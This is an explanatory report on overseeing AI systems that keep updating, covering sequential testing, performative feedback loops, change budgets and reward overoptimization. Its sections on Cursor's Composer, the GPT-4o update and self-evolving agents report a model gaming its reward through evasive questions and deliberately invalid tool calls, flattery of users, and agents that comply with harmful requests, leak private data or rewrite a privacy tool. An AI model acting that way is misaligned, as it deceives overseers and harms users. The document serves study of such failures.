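The last column assumes the company wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of a given size. The number of cases needed grows much more slowly than the levels shrink. Collecting a fresh test set of the original size for each of twenty updates would take twenty times as many labels as the original set, so reusing one set saves many labels even with this crude correction.

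Feng, Pennello and colleagues developed procedures that, when an update passes, transfer its share of the error level to later tests. The procedures can also account for the similar mistakes that successive versions of a model usually make, which leave the tests less independent than the simple correction assumes. In their experiments, these procedures approved many more good updates than earlier methods while still controlling errors.

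TRUST instead raises the standard an update must meet as the next validation question becomes more likely to have been used before. Without this correction, 23% of accepted updates in one set of runs were not improvements. A small correction reduced the figure to 10%, and tripling the correction reduced it to zero. Each figure comes from only a few runs, and Gao and colleagues have no method for working out the right correction from the data.

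Even a reusable holdout goes out of date as fraud changes, so the fraud filter regularly needs new labels.

### Automatic approval between expert reviews

Feng, Emerson and Simon concluded that their automatic rules can't control errors indefinitely without a large loss of performance. They suggested that experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between so that good updates aren't delayed.

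They offered this interval as an example and did not derive it from their simulations. It suits a manufacturer that proposes an update about once a month. Two years of monthly updates cover fewer than two of the 15-step windows, so the controlled rule permits at most 0.4 bad approvals on average. A fraud filter that proposes an update every night would go through more than 45 windows in two years, and the same guarantee would permit more than nine bad approvals. To keep the figure at 0.4, the company would need an expert review about once a month.

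The suggestion also depends on the ranking of versions staying fairly stable between reviews and on the monitoring data representing the people the software serves. The experts must then examine the total change since the last review. If they look only at the latest update, they repeat the comparison that allowed bio-creep.

Giving the software a fresh error allowance after each review is justified only if the reviewers can find and reverse the bad updates from the previous period. Wu and colleagues point out that resetting the allowance does not by itself preserve a lifetime guarantee. If each of ten periods has a 5% limit on the chance of a false acceptance, the chance of at least one across all ten could be 40%.

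## When updates alter the feedback the system learns from

An adaptive system partly produces its own data, although tests of updates use labelled data as a fixed standard. An update changes the system's decisions, which affect what people do next and which outcomes are recorded. The system then learns from those records in its next update.

The fraud filter has two such loops. The first comes from how people respond to it, since fraudsters copy whatever gets through and honest customers switch cards after too many refusals. The second comes from missing labels, because blocking a payment means the filter never gets a label showing whether it was fraudulent.

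### Errors that erase their own evidence

Suppose the company lets the software sort payments into types, such as late-night electronics orders from new customers. Each month the software estimates each type's fraud rate from that month's 20 labelled payments, and it blocks the type if the estimate reaches 80%. A type whose true rate is 60% should be allowed through, but in about 5% of months, 16 or more of its 20 labelled payments will be fraudulent by chance. The software then blocks the type, receives no more labels for it, and so never revises the estimate. After a year it will have wrongly blocked about 47% of these types.

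Errors in the other direction usually don't last. If the filter approves a payment type with 90% fraud after a month with unusually little fraud, it will use the next month's labels to reverse that decision 96 times out of 100. The filter therefore blocks more and more honest customers, even though each estimate is unbiased when the software makes it. Meanwhile, fraud among approved payments falls, so the monitoring shows an improvement.

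The usual remedy, letting a small random sample of blocked payments through, breaks this loop. It doesn't break the one in which fraudsters adapt to the filter, because they have already adapted by the time they send the sampled payments.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues also count fraud detection as performative, because fraudsters adapt to the system in place.

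They analysed repeated retraining, in which a company deploys a version, collects the data that version produces, fits the best new version to those data and deploys that. A version is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data gives the same version back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable version if

ε × β / γ < 1.

The *sensitivity*, ε, is how far the data move when the settings move by one unit. (The distance between two sets of data is the average distance you would have to move the points of one to turn it into the other.) The *smoothness*, β, limits how strongly a shift in the data can pull on the settings. The *strong convexity*, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upward around its best setting. The more sharply it curves, the less a given pull moves the best setting. One round of retraining can multiply the gap between two versions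 by at most εβ/γ.

Suppose fraudsters work out the filter's threshold and disguise their payments to score a little below it. When the threshold falls, their scores fall too, and the next round of retraining lowers the threshold again. If the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1 and the product is ε. Suppose also that 0.80 is stable, and that if the live threshold is off by some amount, the best threshold for the resulting data is off by ε times that amount.

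| Updates so far | Threshold if ε = 0.5 | Threshold if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.742 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Each update halves the threshold's distance from 0.80 at a strength of 0.5 but increases it by a fifth at 1.2, although a filter that started at exactly 0.80 would stay there. Because the labels in this example are complete and prompt, and every update fits its data perfectly, longer gaps between updates would only delay this growth. Partial corrections would not help either, because every correction moves the threshold away from 0.80. They do work if the response runs the other way, so that a threshold below 0.80 makes the best threshold higher than 0.80. At the same strength of 1.2, making half of each correction would then reduce the distance from 0.80 by 90% per update.

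The company can also change the loss by adding a penalty for distance from 0.80. If the penalty is half as strong as the original loss, γ rises from 1 to 1.5 and the product falls from 1.2 to 0.8. This is the leakage that control engineers use, and it has the same drawback.

Perdomo's group tested retraining on 18,357 loan records, with simulated borrowers who could alter three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly, but never settled when they responded strongly. A variant that retrains in small steps also settled when responses were weak, even though none of the response strengths tested met the stricter condition that guarantees it will settle. But the researchers chose the formula for the borrowers' response. A payments company would have to measure how its fraudsters respond, which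 can change whenever they find a new trick.

### Why thresholds break the guarantee

The condition requires that a small change in the settings have only a small effect on the data. This can fail when the outcome depends on a cut-off. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0, and no stable version exists.

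Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that medicine has this structure, because doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of symptoms deteriorate if untreated, treatment halves the risk, and doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of 30% or more. The first model learns from untreated patients and predicts 40%, so doctors treat new patients with these symptoms, and only 20% deteriorate. A model retrained on those records predicts 20%, so doctors stop treating and 40% deteriorate. The next model predicts 40% again, and doctors resume treatment. With yearly retraining and 1,000 such patients a year, 200 would deteriorate one year and 400 the next, although each model describes its training records accurately. The hospital could avoid this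 by recording who received treatment and predicting the risk without it, provided some comparable patients had gone untreated.

The published evidence on clinical retraining mostly concerns drift. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts at emergency triage which patients will be admitted, over six simulated years. It measured AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen admitted patient above one who went home. AUROC averaged 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months, so retraining helped slightly but doing it twice as often added nothing. To test the loop in the example above, a simulation would also have to change patients' outcomes according to the model's predictions. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance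 in medical artificial intelligence*, a perspective article that draws on eye medicine, argues that academic researchers have no systematic science of retraining.

The fraud filter's data can also change abruptly. If a bot sends 5,000 identical test payments that all score 0.79, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79 stops all of them.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by choosing at random between several versions. In the alternating example, the system would predict exactly 0.5 half the time and slightly less the rest of the time. Half of the outcomes would then be 0 and half 1, and no single prediction would do noticeably better on the combined data. Farina and Perdomo prove that a stable mixture of this kind can always be found if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), however abruptly the data respond. The number of deployments needed grows roughly as d × log(1/error), where d is the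 number of adjustable parameters, so cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles it. This could suit a filter with a few thresholds, if the company is willing to choose at random which customers face the stricter version. It would help little with a language model, whose loss isn't convex and whose billions of weights make d enormous.

A less drastic remedy is to retrain on data from several past versions of the system, not just the latest. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining this way settles in a broader class of problems, and found that it settled faster on several standard tests.

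### Updating at once or collecting more data

FDA's distinction between learning and updating matters here because the software can adjust a draft with every new label while the live version keeps deciding payments. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules. *Greedy deploy* releases an adjustment after every observation, while *lazy deploy* adjusts a draft many times before releasing it. The paper proves that both settle if Perdomo's product is below 1 and the data are not too noisy.

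The weakness of greedy deployment is that its target moves whenever the live version changes. With β and γ equal to 1, the pull back towards the stable version is proportional to 1 − ε, so it keeps 80% of its strength when the sensitivity ε is 0.2 but only 10% when it is 0.9. In Mendler-Dünner's bound, the number of updates needed for a given accuracy eventually grows as 1/(1 − ε)², so other things being equal, greedy deployment needs 64 times as many at 0.9 as at 0.2. A lazy draft avoids this because the data don't change until the company releases the draft.

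In their simulations too, greedy deployment did better when the data responded weakly, and lazy deployment did better when they responded strongly. In one run of the credit simulation, they set the sensitivity at 100, about ten thousand times the level at which the proof stops applying. Lazy deployment still clearly beat greedy deployment, and collecting more data between releases improved it further. On simpler synthetic data, short gaps between releases gave faster progress at first, but long gaps did better later. Perchet's batches followed the same pattern in a stable environment.

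Lazy deployment suits the fraud filter because its labels arrive late and every release changes how the company treats customers. It can't help the filter in the right-hand column of the threshold table, though, because each update there already used all the data the previous version could produce.

### A stable version can still be a bad one

Stability means only that the data collected while a version is running give no reason to change it. A filter that blocks every foreign payment is stable, because blocked payments never produce labels that could show that blocking them was a mistake.

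Even with complete labels, the stable version need not have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, plus 0.3 percentage points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 64.3%, because the coin then lands heads 64.3% of the time. A forecast of 75% is inaccurate, since the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time, but its average squared error is lower (0.225 against 0.230) because it makes the coin more predictable.

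The lowest prediction loss isn't necessarily desirable. A bank that exaggerated the risk of some customers could make them easier to predict by charging them so much that more of them defaulted.

The gap between the stable and optimal versions can be much larger than in the coin example. *Outside the Echo Chamber (2021)* constructs a problem in which, whenever the product lies between one half and 1, retraining is sure to settle on the version with the *highest* possible loss. But Perdomo's group proved a limit on how far apart the stable and optimal versions can be, and that limit is proportional to the sensitivity. A company whose decisions barely affect its data can therefore be fairly confident that retraining will settle, and that the result will be close to optimal. If the effect is strong, a system that has stopped changing still needs a review, and the reviewers need evidence from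 outside the feedback loop.

### A coding model that changes every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a loop of this kind. It retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The company uses reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

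Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs automatic tests on the new version and deploys it if they show no significant regression. The company keeps the cycle short partly so that the data come from almost the same version it is training. According to Jackson and colleagues, data from older versions would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

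They report results for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, which serves two versions to separate groups of users at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

These gains are plausible and useful, but Cursor measured them itself and published no sample sizes or margins of error. A model can also raise the first measure, the share of its edits that survive, by avoiding difficult edits, and at one point Composer learned to do something very similar.

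Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, and the share of responses that contained edits started to fall. Engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. In an earlier case, the training software discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

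The broken requests resemble the fraud filter's blocked payments, because in both systems a decision removes the label that would have counted against it. But the filter loses its labels by accident, whereas training rewarded Composer for losing them. A company that discards any feedback should therefore check whether the system can influence which feedback gets discarded.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is a greater risk with live training but also more likely to be caught, since users who need working code will object. This is convincing for failures that users notice quickly. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But a security flaw might take three months to surface. At one release every five hours, about 430 newer versions could have come out by then, and the reward for the flawed code would already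 have shaped the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ratings from ChatGPT users. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

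In that statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

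Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. User ratings start with 20% of the total weight, and each of three changes raises that weight by ten percentage points.

| Weight on ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, before the update | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 30%, with any one change | 0.78 | 0.69 |
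| 50%, with all three | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training favours the honest answer after any one of the changes but the flattering answer after all three, so testing each change separately would not reveal the reversal. The preference reverses abruptly when ratings pass about 43% of the weight, unlike the gradual losses in bio-creep.

OpenAI's offline tests of the combined version looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But users' approval is a poor way to detect a model that has learned to seek approval, and no test measured flattery directly. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' signals were positive. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when test results look good.

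People, not the system itself, assembled the update, examined it and chose to release it, and OpenAI had made only five major updates of this type in about a year. The episode is therefore poor evidence that frequent updates are dangerous, but better evidence about reviews, because the reviewers had a warning from outside the feedback loop and gave more weight to the feedback. The quick recovery also depended on having the previous version ready to restore. If the new version had stayed in use, its users' ratings could have gone into the next update.

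### Agents that learn from their own experience

AI agents can learn without retraining by saving notes on past tasks and consulting them later. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested whether such learning makes agents less safe. They let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and record strategies that worked. Then they asked it to write harmful code.

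Before the three rounds, the agent refused 99.4% of the harmful requests. Afterwards, with the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, although the model's weights had not changed. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the remaining 25% were neither refused nor successful.

Updating a model's weights can also make it less safe. Shao's group trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps on coding problems that the models set for themselves, and measured safety every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually over the run, which suggests that the loss accumulated over many updates rather than coming from a single bad one.

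In their example of a customer service agent, refunds earn good ratings, the agent's memory links refunds with success, and it starts to offer refunds to customers who never asked for one. The researchers tested seven leading models on 40 such cases, with histories they had written by hand. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that chose what had earned good ratings over the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Because the researchers designed the histories to tempt the models, the results show that models can behave this way but don't measure how often they would in ordinary use.

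In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a less contrived history. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks, on websites and in a simulated household, and kept the lessons in a memory. To check whether any loss of safety came from longer prompts distracting the model, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful web requests that succeeded.

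| Model | Before learning | With memories | With extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra text had little effect, so the content of the memories caused most of the loss of safety. Those memories describe how to complete tasks but contain almost nothing about when to decline them. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe, even though each one was harmless by itself.

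Some of the increase occurred because the memories taught agents the correct output format, not because they made agents more willing to do harm. With the right format, an agent could complete a harmful task it had previously tried and failed to do. This explained 39% of the cases that turned from safe to unsafe for Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the simulated household.

Zhao and colleagues checked the household agents every 20 steps. The success rate of harmful requests rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. If deployed agents behave similarly, a first review after several months would come long after most of the loss in safety. Memories of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem, but they also made the agents refuse harmless ones.

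### Tracing failures to updates

Comparing average scores before and after learning can show that an agent has become less safe overall, but not which failures came from the updates, because an agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Shao's experiments for this reason. Its benchmark pairs each learning agent with a copy that can't update itself and gives both the same tests. A separate language model then judges whether a failure came from something the learning agent wrote into its instructions, memory or tools.

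The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, and medical and financial records. Das and colleagues built them on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Learning raised the share of test tasks they completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. However, the learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the copies failed none. In some of these failures, an agent sent private details to someone who didn't need them.

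The zero results from the method, because the researchers searched for tests that the copy passed and the learning agent failed, revising each test up to five times. A fairer comparison includes every version of every test they tried.

| Result across 3,435 attempts | Number |
|---|---|
| Only the learning agent failed | 514 |
| Only the copy failed | 242 |
| Both failed | 591 |

The learning agent failed 32% of these attempts and the copy 24%. This eight-point difference is still important, but it is much smaller than the difference between 44% and 0%. The learning agent was the safer of the two in 242 cases, since single runs vary and some updates may help. Even this comparison is biased against the learning agent, because the search kept revising tests in ways that made that agent fail. The many versions of each test also resemble one another, so the very small p-values in the paper overstate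 the certainty.

Pairing can't identify the update responsible, either. Das and colleagues acknowledge that this would need a copy that differs from the learning agent in only one note or tool. Some of the harmful updates were easy to recognise once found. For example, one agent rewrote a tool that had removed private details by default so that it removed them only on request. Updates to tools were the most dangerous, with failures in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory.

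For Kimi K2.5, whose reasoning is visible, the researchers also built a monitor that reads this reasoning before the agent acts. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught around 90% of the failures that came from altered instructions or memories but only 55% of those from altered tools, because an agent can call a harmful tool without any sign of harm in its reasoning.

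### What to measure in a live system

Companies' figures measure what real users approve of, while the laboratory tests measure harm, using requests that ordinary users seldom send. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. If its agent changed as much as Shao's coding agent did, the number of harmful requests that succeed would rise from 6 a day to 206. A/B tests based on satisfaction would miss this, because 200 requests are a tiny share of the total and the people who sent them got what they wanted. To detect the change, the company has to send its own harmful test requests to each new version.

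An A/B test of one update also covers only one pass through the feedback loop. To measure the whole loop, a company could let the reviewed version serve a random group of users for several months and keep that group's data out of training. A frozen copy that only scores the live system's traffic is a weaker comparison, because the live system has already shaped that traffic. For the fraud filter, the company would apply the reviewed threshold of 0.80 to the payments of, say, 2% of customers. Fraudsters who attack both groups would still use what they learn from one group against the other, so the two would not be completely separate. The 2% would also get worse decisions whenever the updates were improvements.

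## Limits on how far settings may move from the reviewed version

A *change budget* is a limit, fixed in advance, on how far a system may move from the reviewed version before it must stop or go to review. Unlike testing each update or spacing updates out, it limits where the system ends up. Allowing the fraud filter any threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 is a simple change budget.

### What a budget can count

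As with the three filters that ran for thirty nights, the number and size of updates don't determine how far the live version is from the reviewed one (the net distance). A budget could limit the number of updates, their size, the net distance, or the total movement (the path). If the filter starts at 0.80 and makes ten moves of 0.01, its path is 0.10, but its net distance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10, depending on the direction of each move.

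| | Alternately down and up | All downward |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 10 | 10 |
| Size of each | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Path | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Net distance | 0 | 0.10 |
| Final threshold | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Only the net distance from the reviewed setting distinguishes a payment filter that has returned to its original threshold from one that now blocks every payment scored 0.70 or more. Software should check this distance after every update, because the threshold could reach 0.70 and return before anyone reviews it.

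The path, or total distance moved, is also worth tracking. The alternating filter changed its treatment of payments scored between 0.79 and 0.80 every night, so its feedback came from a mixture of two thresholds. A long path with little net distance suggests that the filter is reacting to noise or late labels and should update more slowly. If the path and the net distance grow together, the filter is moving in a consistent direction, and reviewers should find out why. A limit on the path alone would also cap the net distance, but a limit of 0.05 would halt the alternating filter after five nights even though its net distance never exceeded 0.01.

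Limiting the size of each update mostly slows a setting's movement without much reducing how far it eventually moves. Manik and Wang (2026), in *ADAPT*, simulated a scientific journal that screens manuscripts against an adjustable threshold, which starts at 0.45 by default and can't exceed 0.70. They simulated a period of strong disagreement among reviewers and tried six step sizes from 0.01 to 0.10, with one run for each. The main limit on movement was the 0.70 cap, where five of the six runs ended. The run with the smallest steps ended at 0.67. If all the runs started at the default, cutting the step size by 90% reduced the total movement only from 0.25 to 0.22.

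### Measuring behaviour instead of settings

How far a setting has moved is only a rough guide to how much the system's behaviour has changed, even for a single threshold. It is a worse guide for a model with billions of weights, because many weights can change with little effect on the answers, while a small change to a few can alter them a great deal.

A company can measure changes in behaviour directly by storing, say, 10,000 payments at the time of review and replaying them through each new version. The distance is the share of decisions that differ from the reviewed version's. Measuring it doesn't require knowing which decisions were correct, so late chargebacks don't delay it.

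The overall share of decisions that differ can hide changes in rare decisions. If the reviewed version blocks 20 of the 10,000 payments, a version that blocks nothing differs from it on only 0.2% of payments. The company should therefore set separate limits for payments that the reviewed version blocked and payments that it allowed.

A language model's answers seldom match word for word, so counting the answers that differ doesn't work well as a measure of change. The usual alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities that the reviewed and current versions give to possible answers. It also detects shifts in probability that haven't yet changed any decision. Its value depends on which version comes first in the formula, so a limit has to specify the order.

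In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested which kind of distance predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to recognise digits and clothing, continued training it only to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The divergence, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. Total variation, which for a system with definite answers is the share of decisions that differ, accounted for 80%. In language models the divergence accounted for 71%, so it was less reliable but still useful.

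Keeping the divergence low doesn't always protect a model's other abilities. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) taught language models facts from invented news stories, with and without a penalty for diverging from the starting model. Without the penalty, Qwen-2.5-7B's instruction-following score fell from 80.7 to 65.8; with it, the score fell only slightly less, to 69.8. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 85.3 to 68.1 without the penalty and to 64.9 with it. A penalty discourages divergence without capping it, so these results don't refute Shenfeld's, but they give good reason to test important abilities separately.

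### Why small divergences add up to a large one

Suppose a system's outputs follow a normal distribution, and updates move its mean from μ₀ to μ without changing its standard deviation σ. The divergence from the reviewed version is

D = (μ − μ₀)² / (2σ²).

A divergence limit of 0.01 per update allows the mean to move by up to 0.14 standard deviations each time. Divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so ten such moves in one direction produce a divergence of 1.0, not 0.1.

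| Updates in one direction | Shift of the mean, in standard deviations | Sum of the separate divergences | Divergence from reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Someone guessing from a single output whether it came from the reviewed version or the updated one would be right 53% of the time after one update and 76% of the time after ten. To keep the total change from ten updates within 0.1, even if they all move the settings in the same direction, each update would need a limit of 0.001.

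Adding up the separate divergences gives the right average if the updates go in random, unrelated directions, but training updates usually don't, because each one is computed to increase the same reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that under reinforcement learning, divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it does in the table. The paper also notes that PPO, its training algorithm, discourages divergence from a recent version of the model rather than from the starting model. This mainly limits how fast the model changes, so a change budget has to keep measuring divergence from the reviewed version.

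### Where the reward and the goal part

Distance matters especially when a system learns from a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which is itself trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model is most accurate for answers like the ones people compared. If the longer answer was usually better, the reward model may keep rewarding length after answers have become too long. As the language model moves further from its starting point, more of its answers are unlike those the reward model was trained on.

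In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how optimising against a proxy affects the true goal. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every distance from the starting model, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true goal. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against each proxy and tracked the "gold" score from the large model. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

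If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, they found that the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

when the system generates n answers and picks the one the proxy likes best. With reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β ln d).

Here α reflects the early gain and β how quickly the proxy fails. The first curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, which is four times the divergence, the gain has fallen back to zero. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

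| Answers to choose from | Divergence | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. A budget should end before the peak. Stopping early loses little because the curve is nearly flat near the peak. In the table, a system that stops at three-quarters of the peak distance still gets 94% of the maximum gain.

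The peak's position varies too much for one limit to suit every system. The proxy failed more slowly when it was larger or had more data, and reinforcement learning used far more divergence than picking the best answer did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore warn against using divergence to compare different optimisation methods. They add that a very small but well-aimed change could stay within a small divergence budget and still alter behaviour substantially.

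### What later work confirmed and revised

The evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted methods that train no separate reward model. But a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

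Fresh feedback should push the peak further out, because people then judge the model's current answers. Cursor's frequent retraining relies on this. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated that splitting the move into k stages, with a new proxy for each, adds βd ln k to the final score. The peak is then k times as far away, though they expected the formula to stop holding for large k.

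*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of such retraining on a small language model, again with a larger reward model in place of people. After one round, the true score collapsed and turned negative once the divergence passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original model and trained it on a new proxy, the true score at that divergence was still positive in the fourth round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every method tested. New feedback therefore justifies a larger budget, but not one that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

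The amount of feedback matters too, and the 2022 work found no clean rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the divergence budget, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

Once K exceeds ln M, there is no more gain to be had from moving further, only the risk of exploiting the proxy's errors. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the feedback. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much feedback supports only about twice the budget. (The full formula replaces M with a smaller number if comparisons for one question say little about others.)

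Experiments by Aouad and colleagues support slow growth in peak gain more firmly than the exact square-root formula, √ln M. They trained proxies with up to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and ln M explained 99.0%, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. √ln M did significantly better than ln M for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. But the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model to produce answers, and they used no human judgments.

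Nobody measures a live system's true score continuously, so the dashboard can't show where it peaks. A company can look for the peak by having people judge samples from versions at several distances from the reviewed one, and keeping those judgments out of training. If the proxy's score rises from one version to the next but the human judgments don't improve, the budget should end there.

### When the budget runs out

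The software should freeze the settings and call for a review. Freezing is a sensible default because the live version is still within the limit that reviewers accepted. Restoring the reviewed version is a large, sudden change, possibly into an environment that it no longer suits. Restoring makes sense if the reviewed version performs better than the live one on current data, or if the live version is causing serious harm.

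A frozen system can't wait indefinitely for review. Manik and Wang ran their disagreement scenario ten times, and in every run the threshold finished at its cap with 160 to 197 manuscripts still waiting, compared with 26 in their run under ordinary conditions. An editor of a real journal would have to recruit reviewers or reconsider the cap. To avoid this, the company should call the review before the budget runs out. If the fraud filter uses 0.01 of a 0.05 budget each week and reviewers need two weeks' notice, the company should notify them once the filter has used 0.03.

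If updates have damaged a learned model, more training may not repair it. In Wolf's experiments, models that continued from the previous round's version did badly once they had over-optimised. After this happened a second time, their average true score didn't rise above zero in the remaining two rounds. Blending the old and new weights helped on average but didn't rescue the worst cases. The most robust approach was to restart from the original model and keep all the feedback collected since. A company should likewise store the evidence separately from the reviewed version, so that it can restore that version without losing the evidence.

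Updates that can be reversed quickly may move settings further from the reviewed version, because a mistake does harm for less time. Suppose the company will tolerate 70 extra frauds from a bad series of updates and needs seven days to detect the problem. If it can then restore the old threshold at once, the updates may cause up to ten extra frauds a day. If restoring it takes another 21 days because staff must rebuild the model, the limit is 2.5 a day. If harm grows in proportion to distance from the reviewed version, settings that can be restored at once may move four times as far.

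However, restoring settings doesn't undo their effects. Customers whom the filter turned away may not come back, and fraudsters remember what they learned. Ma and Wu found a related problem when they interrupted their simulated agents at 240 points and restarted them. All 240 runs recovered the right final state, but 30 repeated a request they had already made. The repeats were harmless in the simulation, but a repeated refund request might have paid a customer twice. The company can't tell from the system's own log whether an outside action went through just before a crash, so it needs a safeguard on the receiving side, such as a payment service that rejects duplicate refunds.

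Software operations teams use a similar device called an *error budget*, which Google's reliability engineers popularised. If a team promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once failures have used up those minutes, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability.

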